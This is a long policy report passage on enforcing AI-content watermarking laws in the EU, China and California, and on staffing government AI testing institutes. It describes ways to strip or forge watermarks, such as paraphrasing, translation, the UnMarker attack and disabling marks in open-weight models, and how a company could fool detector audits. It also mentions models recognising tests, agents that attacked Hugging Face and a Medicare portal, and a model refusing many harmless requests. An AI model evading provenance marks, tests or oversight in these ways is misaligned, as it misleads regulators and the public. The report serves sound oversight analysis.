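Researchers still use this score, for instance as the detector in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026). The biggest known deployments, at Google and Anthropic, use a different method called SynthID-Text. It draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the secret key gives some candidates an advantage. In its gentlest setting, this leaves the probability of any single answer unchanged, so readers shouldn't notice a loss of quality, but the signal is weaker.

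Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested that setting on two open-weight models in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts, a far looser standard than z = 4. It caught 39% of marked texts at 200 tokens (about 150 English words) and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code, it did little better than guessing. Code leaves the model so little choice that 25% to 31% of the programs were identical character for character with and without the watermark.

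By contrast, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts, using a detection threshold of z = 4. Their watermark biased the model's word choices much more strongly, enough to change what the model writes. Google and Anthropic may use stronger settings or better detectors than Nemecek and colleagues did, but outsiders can't check.

Error rates like these make it risky to judge a single text. If a university scanned 10,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and chatbots had written 100 of them, the detector would catch 39 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. Nearly three-quarters of the students it flagged would be innocent.

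### How people remove marks, and how they add them

Light editing doesn't remove a text watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if an attacker who knew the green lists changed 200 words out of 1,000 in the most damaging way, the z-score would still be about 6.3. An attacker without the lists would do less damage with the same number of changes.

A full rewrite can remove the mark, and it takes no skill. A student can ask a second AI model to paraphrase an essay, or translate it into English and back. Nemecek and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, paraphrasing weakened the mark substantially and translation removed it. They also cite a proof that an attacker who can rewrite text and judge the quality of the result can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. The proof depends on those assumptions, but models that can both rewrite and judge text are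 now cheap.

Image watermarks are more likely to survive ordinary handling than a deliberate attack. UnMarker, an attack that researchers at the University of Waterloo published in 2025, works without access to the detector. In their tests, it reduced detection of the most resistant type of watermark to at most 43%. Professional forgers have a reason to run such software, unlike people who post pictures from their phones.

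Tools that claim to remove marks are popular. After Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, one such tool collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

People can also add marks to human work. A politician who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could run it through an AI editor, ask for a trivial change and show that the file carries an AI watermark. Human work also gets marked innocently, as when somebody asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a letter. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark records the model's involvement and doesn't show who wrote the text. Before calling marked content fake, an official should therefore ask what the AI system did to it.

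A file's two marks can also conflict. After editing, for example, the signed record may label the file as a photograph while the pixels still carry an AI watermark. An investigator needs to know which editing steps could have caused this.

### The marking laws in force

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, sound and video that their AI systems generate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Companies and professionals must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it.

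China's measures rely more on visible labels and on platforms, which must check uploads for hidden metadata. If a file has no such metadata but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. California's law covers only large providers and does not apply to text.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
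| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older generators | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it |
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate content | Online services that generate content | Providers with more than one million monthly users |
| Content | Text, images, sound, video | Text, images, sound, video, virtual scenes | Images, sound, video |
| Hidden mark | Any method that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible | Metadata; the state encourages watermarks | A hidden disclosure that identifies the provider and the system |
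| Detection | Output must be detectable as AI-made | Platforms check uploads | Providers offer a free public tool |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Penalties in existing Chinese laws | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

The EU's law leaves the method open, so most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Providers who sign the code must put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in most images, sound and video. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short texts are exempt. The watermark is compulsory for free-form text above 200 tokens, although the code says it may be less reliable there than in very long texts. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector missed most marked texts of around 200 tokens.

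The code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026). Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that choose another method must be able to show that it meets Article 50's requirements, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of products such as toys, will do most of the enforcement, while the EU AI Office handles the systems it supervises.

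### How many companies mark their content

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. The study was done more than a year before the law required marking, so it is a poor guide to who complies now, but an authority that repeats it could use the result as a baseline.

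Text watermarks were even rarer. Google has used one in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 would have one. OpenAI had built one by 2024 but decided not to release it, partly because, with so many users, even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations.

Platforms' own figures aren't enough to judge how well marking works. TikTok says that it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, but nobody can calculate its success rate without knowing how many AI videos it missed. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. One video is too small a sample to judge any platform, but a regulator could run the same test with several hundred files for very little money.

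An inspector of image generators also needs few samples. If all 60 pictures in a sample carry the mark, the inspector can be about 95% confident that the generator marks at least 95% of its output. This holds only if the 60 resemble what ordinary users make. A company might mark pictures made on its website but not those made in its phone app or by other businesses through its programming interface, so the inspector should test each separately.

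### Detectors and keys

An inspector needs the company's detector to check any marking except metadata. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows how hard it is to check without one. It describes an attempt to establish from the outside whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 carried a watermark, as the company said it did.

His method used the fact that a watermark key makes certain words more likely depending on the words before them. He asked the model to write a sentence that ended in a number, then choose one of four fruits. If the model is watermarked, changing the number should shift its choice towards a particular fruit, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A published version of this test worked on a small model that he had watermarked himself, but none of the ten versions he tried on Claude found a watermark.

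He then redesigned the test around 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. How often Fable picked its most common fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. These refusals made the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. Another model, which had no watermark, varied by 59 points.

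By November, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, so Desyatirikov tested them again. The variation in Claude Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 to 47 points, in much the same pattern as Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed nothing. He thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but adds that only Anthropic's detector can show whether the answers carry a mark.

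The main test alone used more than 13,000 answers. If a specialist can't prove from the outside that an openly announced watermark exists, a regulator is unlikely to be able to prove that a watermark is absent.

The EU code addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to make their detectors available, and to let regulators, police, journalists and researchers use them for free and without limits on volume. Signatories may withhold text detectors from the general public for now, because the results can mislead. A company that closes without a replacement must give its detector to the authorities, which will then need somebody to keep old software running for years.

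An authority with a detector can easily check whether a company marks its text, even if the watermark is too weak for officials to trust the verdict on any single essay. It could ask a chatbot for 20 answers of 200 tokens each and run them all through the detector. If the error rates match those in the test by Nemecek and colleagues, a chatbot that marks its text should produce about eight positive results, while one that doesn't would produce three or more only about once in a thousand such checks.

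The company still runs the detector and could cheat, for instance by keeping a copy of everything its chatbot writes and comparing submissions with those copies. A missing watermark would then look like a working one. Inspectors should mix in human texts and answers from other chatbots, and lightly edit some of the samples. They also need the detector's numerical score, because a yes or no doesn't show how close each text came to the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues note that public detectors calculate a score but don't show it.

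An authority that held a developer's watermark keys could run its own checks without the developer seeing what it tested. But anyone who stole the keys could forge the marks or remove them more easily, so the authority would need security as good as the developer's. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the developer can add. If developers adopted them, regulators could check content without holding secret keys.

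Another reason to inspect how companies manage their keys is to check whether watermarks can identify customers. Anthropic says that its watermark can't identify a person or organisation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by seeing which key matched. No outside test can rule this out, so an auditor has to inspect the company's systems. The inspector should also ask when the watermark is automatically turned off. Developers have good reason to disable it for predictable text such as code, where it is nearly undetectable anyway. In the same tests, watermarking made one model's programs about 3 percentage points less likely to work and had no measurable effect on the other's. No company has disclosed whether it disables its watermark for predictable text.

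Finally, an official who finds a suspicious picture online doesn't know whose detector to try, and trying the detectors of all 190 signatories one at a time is impractical. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could use a shared detector, a standard way to send queries, or a public tag in each file that identifies the right detector.

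### A test bench of altered files

A mark isn't much use if cropping a picture removes it. The code lists the treatments that marks should survive, including compression, mirroring, screenshots, printing and scanning, replaying a recording into a microphone, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back.

But it doesn't specify how many marks must survive each treatment. There are no recognised benchmarks yet, so companies test their own marks against their own standards, subject to review by the authorities. A company could report excellent results after cropping its test pictures by only 2%. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that a provider must show at an audit that its marks are persistent, robust and independently verifiable. To check this, an authority needs its own collection of files and a fixed set of alterations to apply to them.

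An image-processing engineer could build a test from 100 pictures per generator, each altered in 15 ways. For 50 generators, that makes 75,000 files, which a program can create and submit. The engineer should keep some alterations secret and change them now and then, so that companies can't tune their marks to the test.

A regulator also needs linguists to check watermarks in text, because watermarks don't work equally well in every language. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found quality and detectability varied between them. The EU has 24 official languages, and an authority in Estonia can't assume that results in English apply to Estonian.

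The bench also needs plenty of unmarked material to measure false alarms. The images should include photographs from many cameras, drawings and pictures from other companies' generators. The text should include repetitive writing, such as contracts, and human writing that a chatbot has lightly edited. Few error rates have been published for such mixed text, although it may be the kind officials see most often. A statistician has to choose the sample sizes, because a few hundred texts are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000.

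### Evidence that stands up in court

A company facing a €15 million fine will question every step of the test. The inspector should therefore record the account, the prompt, the product version and the download time, and keep the original file. Under the code, the authority can also download a detection result that carries the company's digital signature, a hash of the file and a timestamp. With that result, the company would struggle to deny that its own detector had found no mark in the file.

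This proves what the detector reported, but not that the report was right. If the case depends on a text watermark, a statistician will have to explain the score to judges. The chance that a human wrote the text depends partly on how rarely human texts score this high but also, as the university example shows, on how many of the texts came from a chatbot. A common mistake is to conclude that if only 3 human texts in 100,000 score this high, the chance of a human author is 3 in 100,000. Google's published detector can also give a third result, "uncertain", and courts would do well to accept it as an answer.

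Cases against companies are easier than cases about a single essay, because the inspector collected the samples and knows that they are AI-made. The hardest argument is likely to be about the law's wording, which requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". A company can claim that no watermark would have survived. An authority that has run the same tests on several companies' files can rebut that claim if competitors' marks survived.

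People accused of passing off AI text as their own are in a worse position, because the company sets the threshold, runs the detector and handles complaints about it. Nemecek and colleagues want published error rates and a route for disputing results that doesn't depend on the company alone. A public laboratory could provide that route by running its own test on the disputed text, if it had access to the score.

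### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually switch off its watermark, because the watermark is a separate step in the software that runs the model. With some image generators, this has meant deleting a line from that software. Signed metadata has a similar weakness. A program that signs files on a user's computer has to keep the private key there, where the user can copy it. The code accepts that such keys can't always be kept safe.

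Article 50 also leaves a gap. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, it applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not to the models inside them. Systems released under open-source licences aren't exempt. A company that builds an image app on an open-weight model must therefore mark the pictures, but a developer that publishes only the model has no such duty. The code only encourages developers to build watermarking into their models. The labelling rules don't cover someone who runs the model for private purposes.

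Developers can train a model to watermark its ordinary output, which leaves no separate watermarking step for a user to delete. This makes the watermark harder to remove, but a user can still weaken it by training the model further. People can also remove the watermark from another company's chatbot text by having an unmarked open-weight model rewrite it on a laptop.

An enforcer can still act against the businesses that operate the apps and websites most people use instead of running models themselves. Inspectors can test those products like any others and ask app stores to remove the ones that don't comply. Starting in 2027, California's 2025 amendment will go further and bar websites that host AI systems from knowingly offering any that don't add the required hidden disclosures. Such a rule could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it can't remove copies that people already have.

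In theory, forensic detectors could identify unmarked AI content by looking for traces of AI, but according to the EU code they are too immature to meet the law's requirements. Another approach is to sign genuine photographs in the camera, so that a newspaper can show its picture is real. This helps with pictures from professional photographers, but not with the millions taken on older phones.

### A poor use of scarce experts?

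Critics can fairly say that marking laws affect harmless users more than fraudsters. A bakery that makes a poster with a popular app will comply without knowing it, but a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice will use a tool that doesn't mark its output. The engineers and statisticians who check watermarks could instead test whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons, where a single failure could kill many more people.

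The objection is strongest for text. Paraphrasing removes the mark, the detector misses many short passages, and a false accusation can ruin a student's career. An authority with too few statisticians should do little more than check that large companies mark their text and offer a working detector.

The reply is more convincing for images, sound and video. Many people who spread a fake picture didn't make it and have no reason to remove its mark. If the big generators mark their output and platforms read the marks, a viewer may see a label before sharing the picture. Removing a watermark also takes enough effort to deter a teenager who has faked a picture of a classmate, though perhaps not an intelligence agency.

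Most of the work doesn't need the people who test for dangerous abilities either. Once an engineer has built the test bench, technicians can collect the samples and software can alter and submit them. The EU's 27 member states could share one bench, and each would then need only a few people to investigate complaints and prepare cases. Statisticians would have to set the error rates and give evidence in the few disputes that reach court.

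Companies would also have less reason to mark their content if nobody checked. A watermark costs money to build and annoys some customers, several of whom cancelled their Claude subscriptions over it. A company that complied would be at a disadvantage if its rivals secretly didn't. A few well-chosen tests a year would prevent this at little cost.

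## Whether governments can hire and keep the people

Technicians can do most watermark checking. Capability evaluation, red teaming and incident response need specialists whom AI developers also want to hire and can pay far more than governments can. Britain has recruited a good number of these specialists, and the EU some after long delays. The US government has funded only a small testing team.

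### Staff and budgets

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical; it now has more than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of UK AISI's total (2026) | $10 million in fiscal year 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 in mid-2026, including more than 40 in the safety unit | €46.5 million in early funding |

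The British headcount for 2025 and the EU funding figure come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Lawmakers said the US centre should get "up to $10,000,000" in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks government spending. A letter from House members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), gives the same amount. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the total at $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which is spread over two years.

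Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The loan probably explains the difference. At $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's budget is about $89 million, which is about nine times $10 million but six times $15 million.

The centre's funding may rise. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show a request to increase it from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, so the centre might have fewer scientists to borrow from the rest of the agency. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in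 committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

The EU's AI Office reached its opening-day staffing target about two years late. In February 2024, the Commission planned for about 100 staff, 80 of them from outside, according to Euronews (2024). By May it was promising more than 140 from the day the office opened that June, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported. But in early 2025 the office had only about 85 staff, around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, according to an article in European Business Review. By the autumn it had more than 125 and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 if nobody had left. In mid-2026 the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had "more than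 140" staff.

The total also overstates how many people supervise developers, because many of the office's staff promote the use of AI or fund research. The two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 people in the summer of 2026, including lawyers and administrators, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The EU therefore has fewer technical staff working on advanced models than Britain, which has no such law to enforce.

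### What the jobs offer

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 posts in the two enforcement units, to be filled during 2027. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists jobs for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, so not all the recruits will be able to test a model. It doesn't give the number of posts for each job. The hiring depends on the EU's next budgets, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop it.

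The technology specialists can come from any of ten backgrounds, including machine learning, red teaming and software engineering. The list also covers social scientists who can design experiments, people who know how to protect a model's files from theft, auditors, forecasters, and specialists in chemical or biological weapons. The Commission also wants people who can explain complex technical ideas in plain language.

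| Employer | Pay for technical staff | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000 in 2025 advertisements, with little tax | EU citizens with two EU languages |
| UK AISI | Above usual civil service rates | People of nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| CAISSI | Up to $195,200 on the main federal pay scale in Washington (2025); some senior scientists can get more | Mostly US citizens, as in other federal jobs |
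| Leading AI developers | Often more than $1 million in salary and shares; hundreds of millions in a few cases | Anyone who can get a visa |

A leading developer can pay an engineer more than eight times the top of the EU range. No government will close that gap, but the British record suggests that governments can recruit experts without doing so. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The EU's safety unit has also attracted good people, including Simon Möller from Google. One attraction may be the chance to work on several companies' unreleased models.

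Slow hiring may be a bigger problem than low pay, because it can drive away candidates who had already accepted the lower salary. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that applicants to the AI Office took other jobs while they waited. The 2026 procedure will do little to help, because applicants still have to wait for a post. They had until 8 September to join a database, which the Commission searches whenever a post becomes free. It may then invite the best matches to a computer-based test and an interview, but it doesn't have to offer them a job afterwards.

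Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. The AI Office closed applications for a lead scientific adviser in December 2024 and still had nobody in the job the following autumn. By August 2026 it had a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University.

The citizenship rule makes the search harder. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts have European nationality, and many who do move to the US or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission is also under some pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. UK AISI avoids most of these constraints. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

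Governments can lose the experts they hire. The Commission's new contracts start at one year and can last no more than six, so even an excellent evaluator eventually has to leave or find another kind of post. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. CAISI has also lost staff. It has no permanent director, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration plans to move three of its senior officials, both of which will make recruiting harder.

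### Other ways to get expertise

**Special pay** is the simplest remedy. The Institute for Progress recommends paying CAISI's scientists and engineers no less than the top grade of the main federal scale, and paying senior researchers and team leaders more under existing exceptions for scientific posts. This could attract a few people who want to work in government but can't afford the largest pay cuts. It won't attract those who care mostly about money, and it may annoy experienced civil servants who earn less than the newcomers.

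Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", working in government for a few years and then leaving. Somebody who trained models at a developer last year knows things that a career official can't, such as which shortcuts engineers take before a release. But that knowledge goes out of date, and the person who designed a test may have left by the time it breaks. A team of short-term staff therefore needs some permanent members, very good records, and rules for people who expect to go back to a developer.

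Secondments work best for rare knowledge. A nuclear scientist from the US Department of Energy could spend three months helping to design a test, for example. American law also lets agencies borrow staff from universities and state governments. The Institute for Progress calls these arrangements piecemeal and thinks they wouldn't be enough even for a limited version of CAISSI. A lender may also want its people back during a crisis, when the borrower needs them most.

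The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model. This gives the office access to experts in far more specialities than it could employ. But the members have other jobs. If each gave one day a month, the panel would supply about as much work as three or four full-time employees, and no member would be on call for an emergency such as an AI agent attacking a hospital.

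Contracted laboratories can supply things that an institute rarely needs, such as a secure biology laboratory or a team that knows industrial control systems. The Institute for Progress sets aside about 10% of its proposed staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. The institute still needs enough expertise to write the specification and notice a poor test. A laboratory that works with models without safeguards also needs security as good as the institute's, which can be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with high-security computing that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

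Training is the only one of these methods that adds to the total number of experts. Congress is considering a foundation attached to NIST, which could raise private money for fellowships. A good software engineer can probably learn to run existing tests within months, but learning to design new ones takes much longer. Training also makes the engineer more attractive to AI developers.

### How many people would be enough?

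Suppose a national institute tests 20 models a year, slightly more than UK AISI averaged in its first two years. It tests each one in four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Commission is recruiting specialists in the same areas. The institute follows UK AISI's three tiers, so every model gets light tests in every area, half of these lead to standard tests, and a quarter lead to elevated ones with full expert red teaming. Each employee works 42 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training.

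| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests | 80 tests; 2 people for 2 weeks each | 7.6 |
| Standard tests | 40 tests; 3 people for 2 weeks each | 5.7 |
| Elevated tests | 20 tests; 5 people for 5 weeks each | 11.9 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 20 models; 4 people for 4 weeks each | 7.6 |
| Design of new tests | 5 people per risk area | 20.0 |
| Software and security engineering | A fixed team | 6.0 |
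| Watching tests around the clock | One post, always staffed | 6.0 |
| Managers and support staff | One for every 8 technical staff | 8.1 |
| **Total** | | **73** |

The numbers of people per test are guesses. The share of support staff comes from the Institute for Progress, which found six to ten technical staff for each support worker at comparable organisations.

The think tank also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It adds 10% for other overheads, and a further 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. By this method, 73 people would cost about $33 million a year, and CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 22. The think tank's own estimates are $26 million for a limited centre and $84 million for one that could do everything the administration has asked of it.

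Two assumptions matter much more than the others. The first is how often a light test leads to an elevated one. If every model were capable enough to need elevated tests in all four areas, the institute would need about 120 people to test the same number of models. A government that plans its staffing only from the number of new models will therefore hire too few people as models improve.

Staffing needs also depend on how long tests last. The Institute for Progress expects that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move on to other work. UK AISI's experience suggests tests may become outdated much sooner, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved in hours a test that was supposed to last for months. If the institute had to double its design team, it would need about 95 people.

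A regulator needs more staff than a testing institute because it has to build legal cases. Suppose the EU AI Office assigned a case team of four to each of ten large developers, with one person for each kind of job in the Commission's advertisement. That would add 40 people and bring the total to about 113. The two enforcement units would have 111 by the end of 2027 if the Commission filled all the new posts and nobody left. Even then they would be short of staff, because they also enforce rules on prohibited uses of AI and high-risk systems.

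The think tank Pour Demain has proposed that the EU have 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The office would need roughly that many if every model required elevated tests, so the proposal is reasonable for an office that does most of its own testing. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 in the two units. An office that bought most of its tests from contractors could manage with fewer, as long as it kept enough evaluators to check the contractors' work.

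### A study of 24 countries

Most governments are much further from having these teams. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from advanced AI.

| Area | Countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
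| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 |
| Red teaming, system tests and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Sharing warnings and running exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controls on risky systems, such as limits and suspensions | 5 of 24 |

The researchers attribute the uneven progress on research and red teaming to the need for specialist teams, tools and steady funding. A small committee is enough for a country to adopt an international standard, but not to test a model.

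The evidence for 130 yes-or-no questions came from laws, official announcements and other public documents. The answers placed each country in one of five tiers in each of 22 areas, and the top two tiers counted as relatively stable. For incident reporting, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a particular case. General cybersecurity rules didn't count.

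The result for red teaming is a poor measure of what governments can do. A country could qualify if its institutions had published the results of attacks on a model and of tests on a whole system, and the researchers accepted company reports as evidence. The US could therefore qualify on reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, even if no American official had ever tested a model. The researchers also treated a lack of public evidence as a "no", so a country that tests models in secret could score badly. They didn't count staff either, so two evaluators who publish their results might score much the same as a team of fifty.

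The sample isn't typical of the world either. It includes 13 high-income countries and only three lower-middle- or low-income ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), and the researchers chose countries partly because they could find information on them. A random sample would probably score lower. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for the same EU laws. The writing team comes from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. Several Chinese AI developers also contributed, so some of those involved have an interest in how China appears. The study publishes its criteria, so others can check the scores, and it gives no overall ranking.

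Some answers have changed since the researchers stopped counting new laws and institutions on 31 August 2026. After that date, the US published its key practices on incidents and Australia announced compulsory reporting. We can't tell from either change whether anyone qualified will read the reports.

### Can AI replace some of the evaluators?

AI tools already do some of this work. They write attacks on safeguards, grade answers and search test records for cheating. Reading the records is a good place to start using them, because evaluators often have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was faulty. An AI tool can pick out the 20 pages that an expert should read.

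AI may save less staff time than it seems to. In the example above, halving the staff time for light and standard tests would reduce the 73 staff by only seven or eight, because most of them do other work. If AI also halved the work of designing tests, the institute could manage with about 54 people. But designing a test includes deciding which threats matter and what score should worry a minister, and a government should be slowest to hand over those decisions.

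Developers can use the same tools to build models faster. If the institute had to test 40 models a year, it would need about 84 people even with all of these savings. So AI could let each evaluator do much more without reducing the number of evaluators the government needs.

Using AI tools also creates work, because staff have to check a sample of the results. If the tool comes from a different developer, the records of an unreleased model would pass through a competitor's computers. An institute could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model may be less capable and would need engineers to maintain it.

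A government with a small budget should still automate as much routine testing as it can. It should use the time saved for expert tests and for checking the tools, and it should not cut jobs until it has seen how many mistakes the tools make.

### What smaller countries can share

Few countries can afford 73 specialists, and most don't need that many. A frontier model is much the same in every country, so there is little point in 50 governments each testing whether it can help make a virus. Countries with fewer specialists can use free software such as Inspect, take part in joint tests, and read the findings of larger institutes. The EU has gone further by giving 27 countries a single supervisor for general-purpose models.

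The World Internet Conference recommends cheap public tools in local languages, regional training, and technical support that lasts for years. It stresses that countries should be able to maintain the tools themselves. This is sensible, because a testing program that nobody in the country can repair will be useless after a few model releases. The conference also suggests common fields on incident forms and named specialists in each country whom others can contact. Both would cost very little, and a named contact would have helped Australia when OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox.

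Governments will find it harder to rely on each other's results. The conference suggests starting with joint evaluations and only gradually moving towards mutual recognition. A small country that accepts a British finding has to trust Britain's methods, and may learn the result only when Britain chooses to publish it. The model Britain tested may also differ from the version the small country's citizens use, or behave differently in their language.

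Governments have to do some of this work themselves, because another country can't decide when to warn the public, monitor the government's networks, or order a local company to preserve its records. For a country with no frontier developer, a reasonable minimum might be two experienced evaluators to interpret foreign results and test local-language versions, a model specialist to help with incidents, and a lawyer. Duty officers at the national cyber security centre could take incident reports at night. This would require only four new posts, but losing one evaluator would halve the testing team.

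A small country could also lend an evaluator to a larger institute for a year or two. The institute would gain a skilled tester who speaks another language, and the evaluator would return home with experience of unreleased models and knowing whom to contact. Such a loan should be easier to arrange with UK AISI, which is open to nearly all nationalities, than with the European Commission, whose posts are open only to EU citizens.

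## Whom the testers depend on for access and independence

Even an excellent evaluator can test only what a developer makes available. New York State has launched a testing programme with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. But it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports. Its scientists may learn a lot about chatbots that anyone can use, but they will learn much less about agents in internal training or evaluation, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

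Testers also depend on whoever pays them, appoints their director and decides what they may publish. This dependence caused the US centre, CAISI, more visible trouble in 2026 than access to models did.

### What each kind of access can show

Officials should settle on a question first and then ask for the access that can answer it.

| Access | Question it can help answer | What the tester may still not know |
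|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get the released product to do? | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Model without safeguards | What could the model do for somebody who got past the filters? | What further training would bring out |
| Internal logs | What has the model done in tests and in use? | Anything the developer didn't record or hand over |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | What happens inside the model, and what could a thief train it to do? | How the company runs and monitors it |
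| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem, and why did managers release the model anyway? | Whether the account is true, unless records support it |

More intrusive access isn't always more useful. METR could explain the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let it read the agents' messages. If OpenAI had given it a copy of the weights but no logs, METR could have studied the agents' capabilities, but not what 1,200 of them did over three days in July.

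Access to a model's weights is more useful when testers suspect that the model recognises tests. Researchers can then look for signs of recognition in its internal activity, even if its written output never mentions being tested. These methods are still unreliable. Each extra copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft, so testers may have to work on the developer's premises.

Interviews take comparatively few resources. An engineer may remember that managers dropped a test to meet a launch date, which wouldn't appear in a log of the model's answers.

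### When a developer refuses

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements too.

If a developer refuses to cooperate, neither institute can force it to. They can test the public version, as New York does, or complain. A developer can also cooperate half-heartedly, for example by sending a model two days before its release. The public may never find out, because the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

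A government can still put pressure on a developer by other means. The Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A developer that has seen this happen may be more reluctant to refuse a "voluntary" test. But it can't know what would happen if it refused, because the government has published no rule on when it will act. Five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in August and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models.

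The EU has written the consequences into law. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026:

- **Article 91:** officials can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
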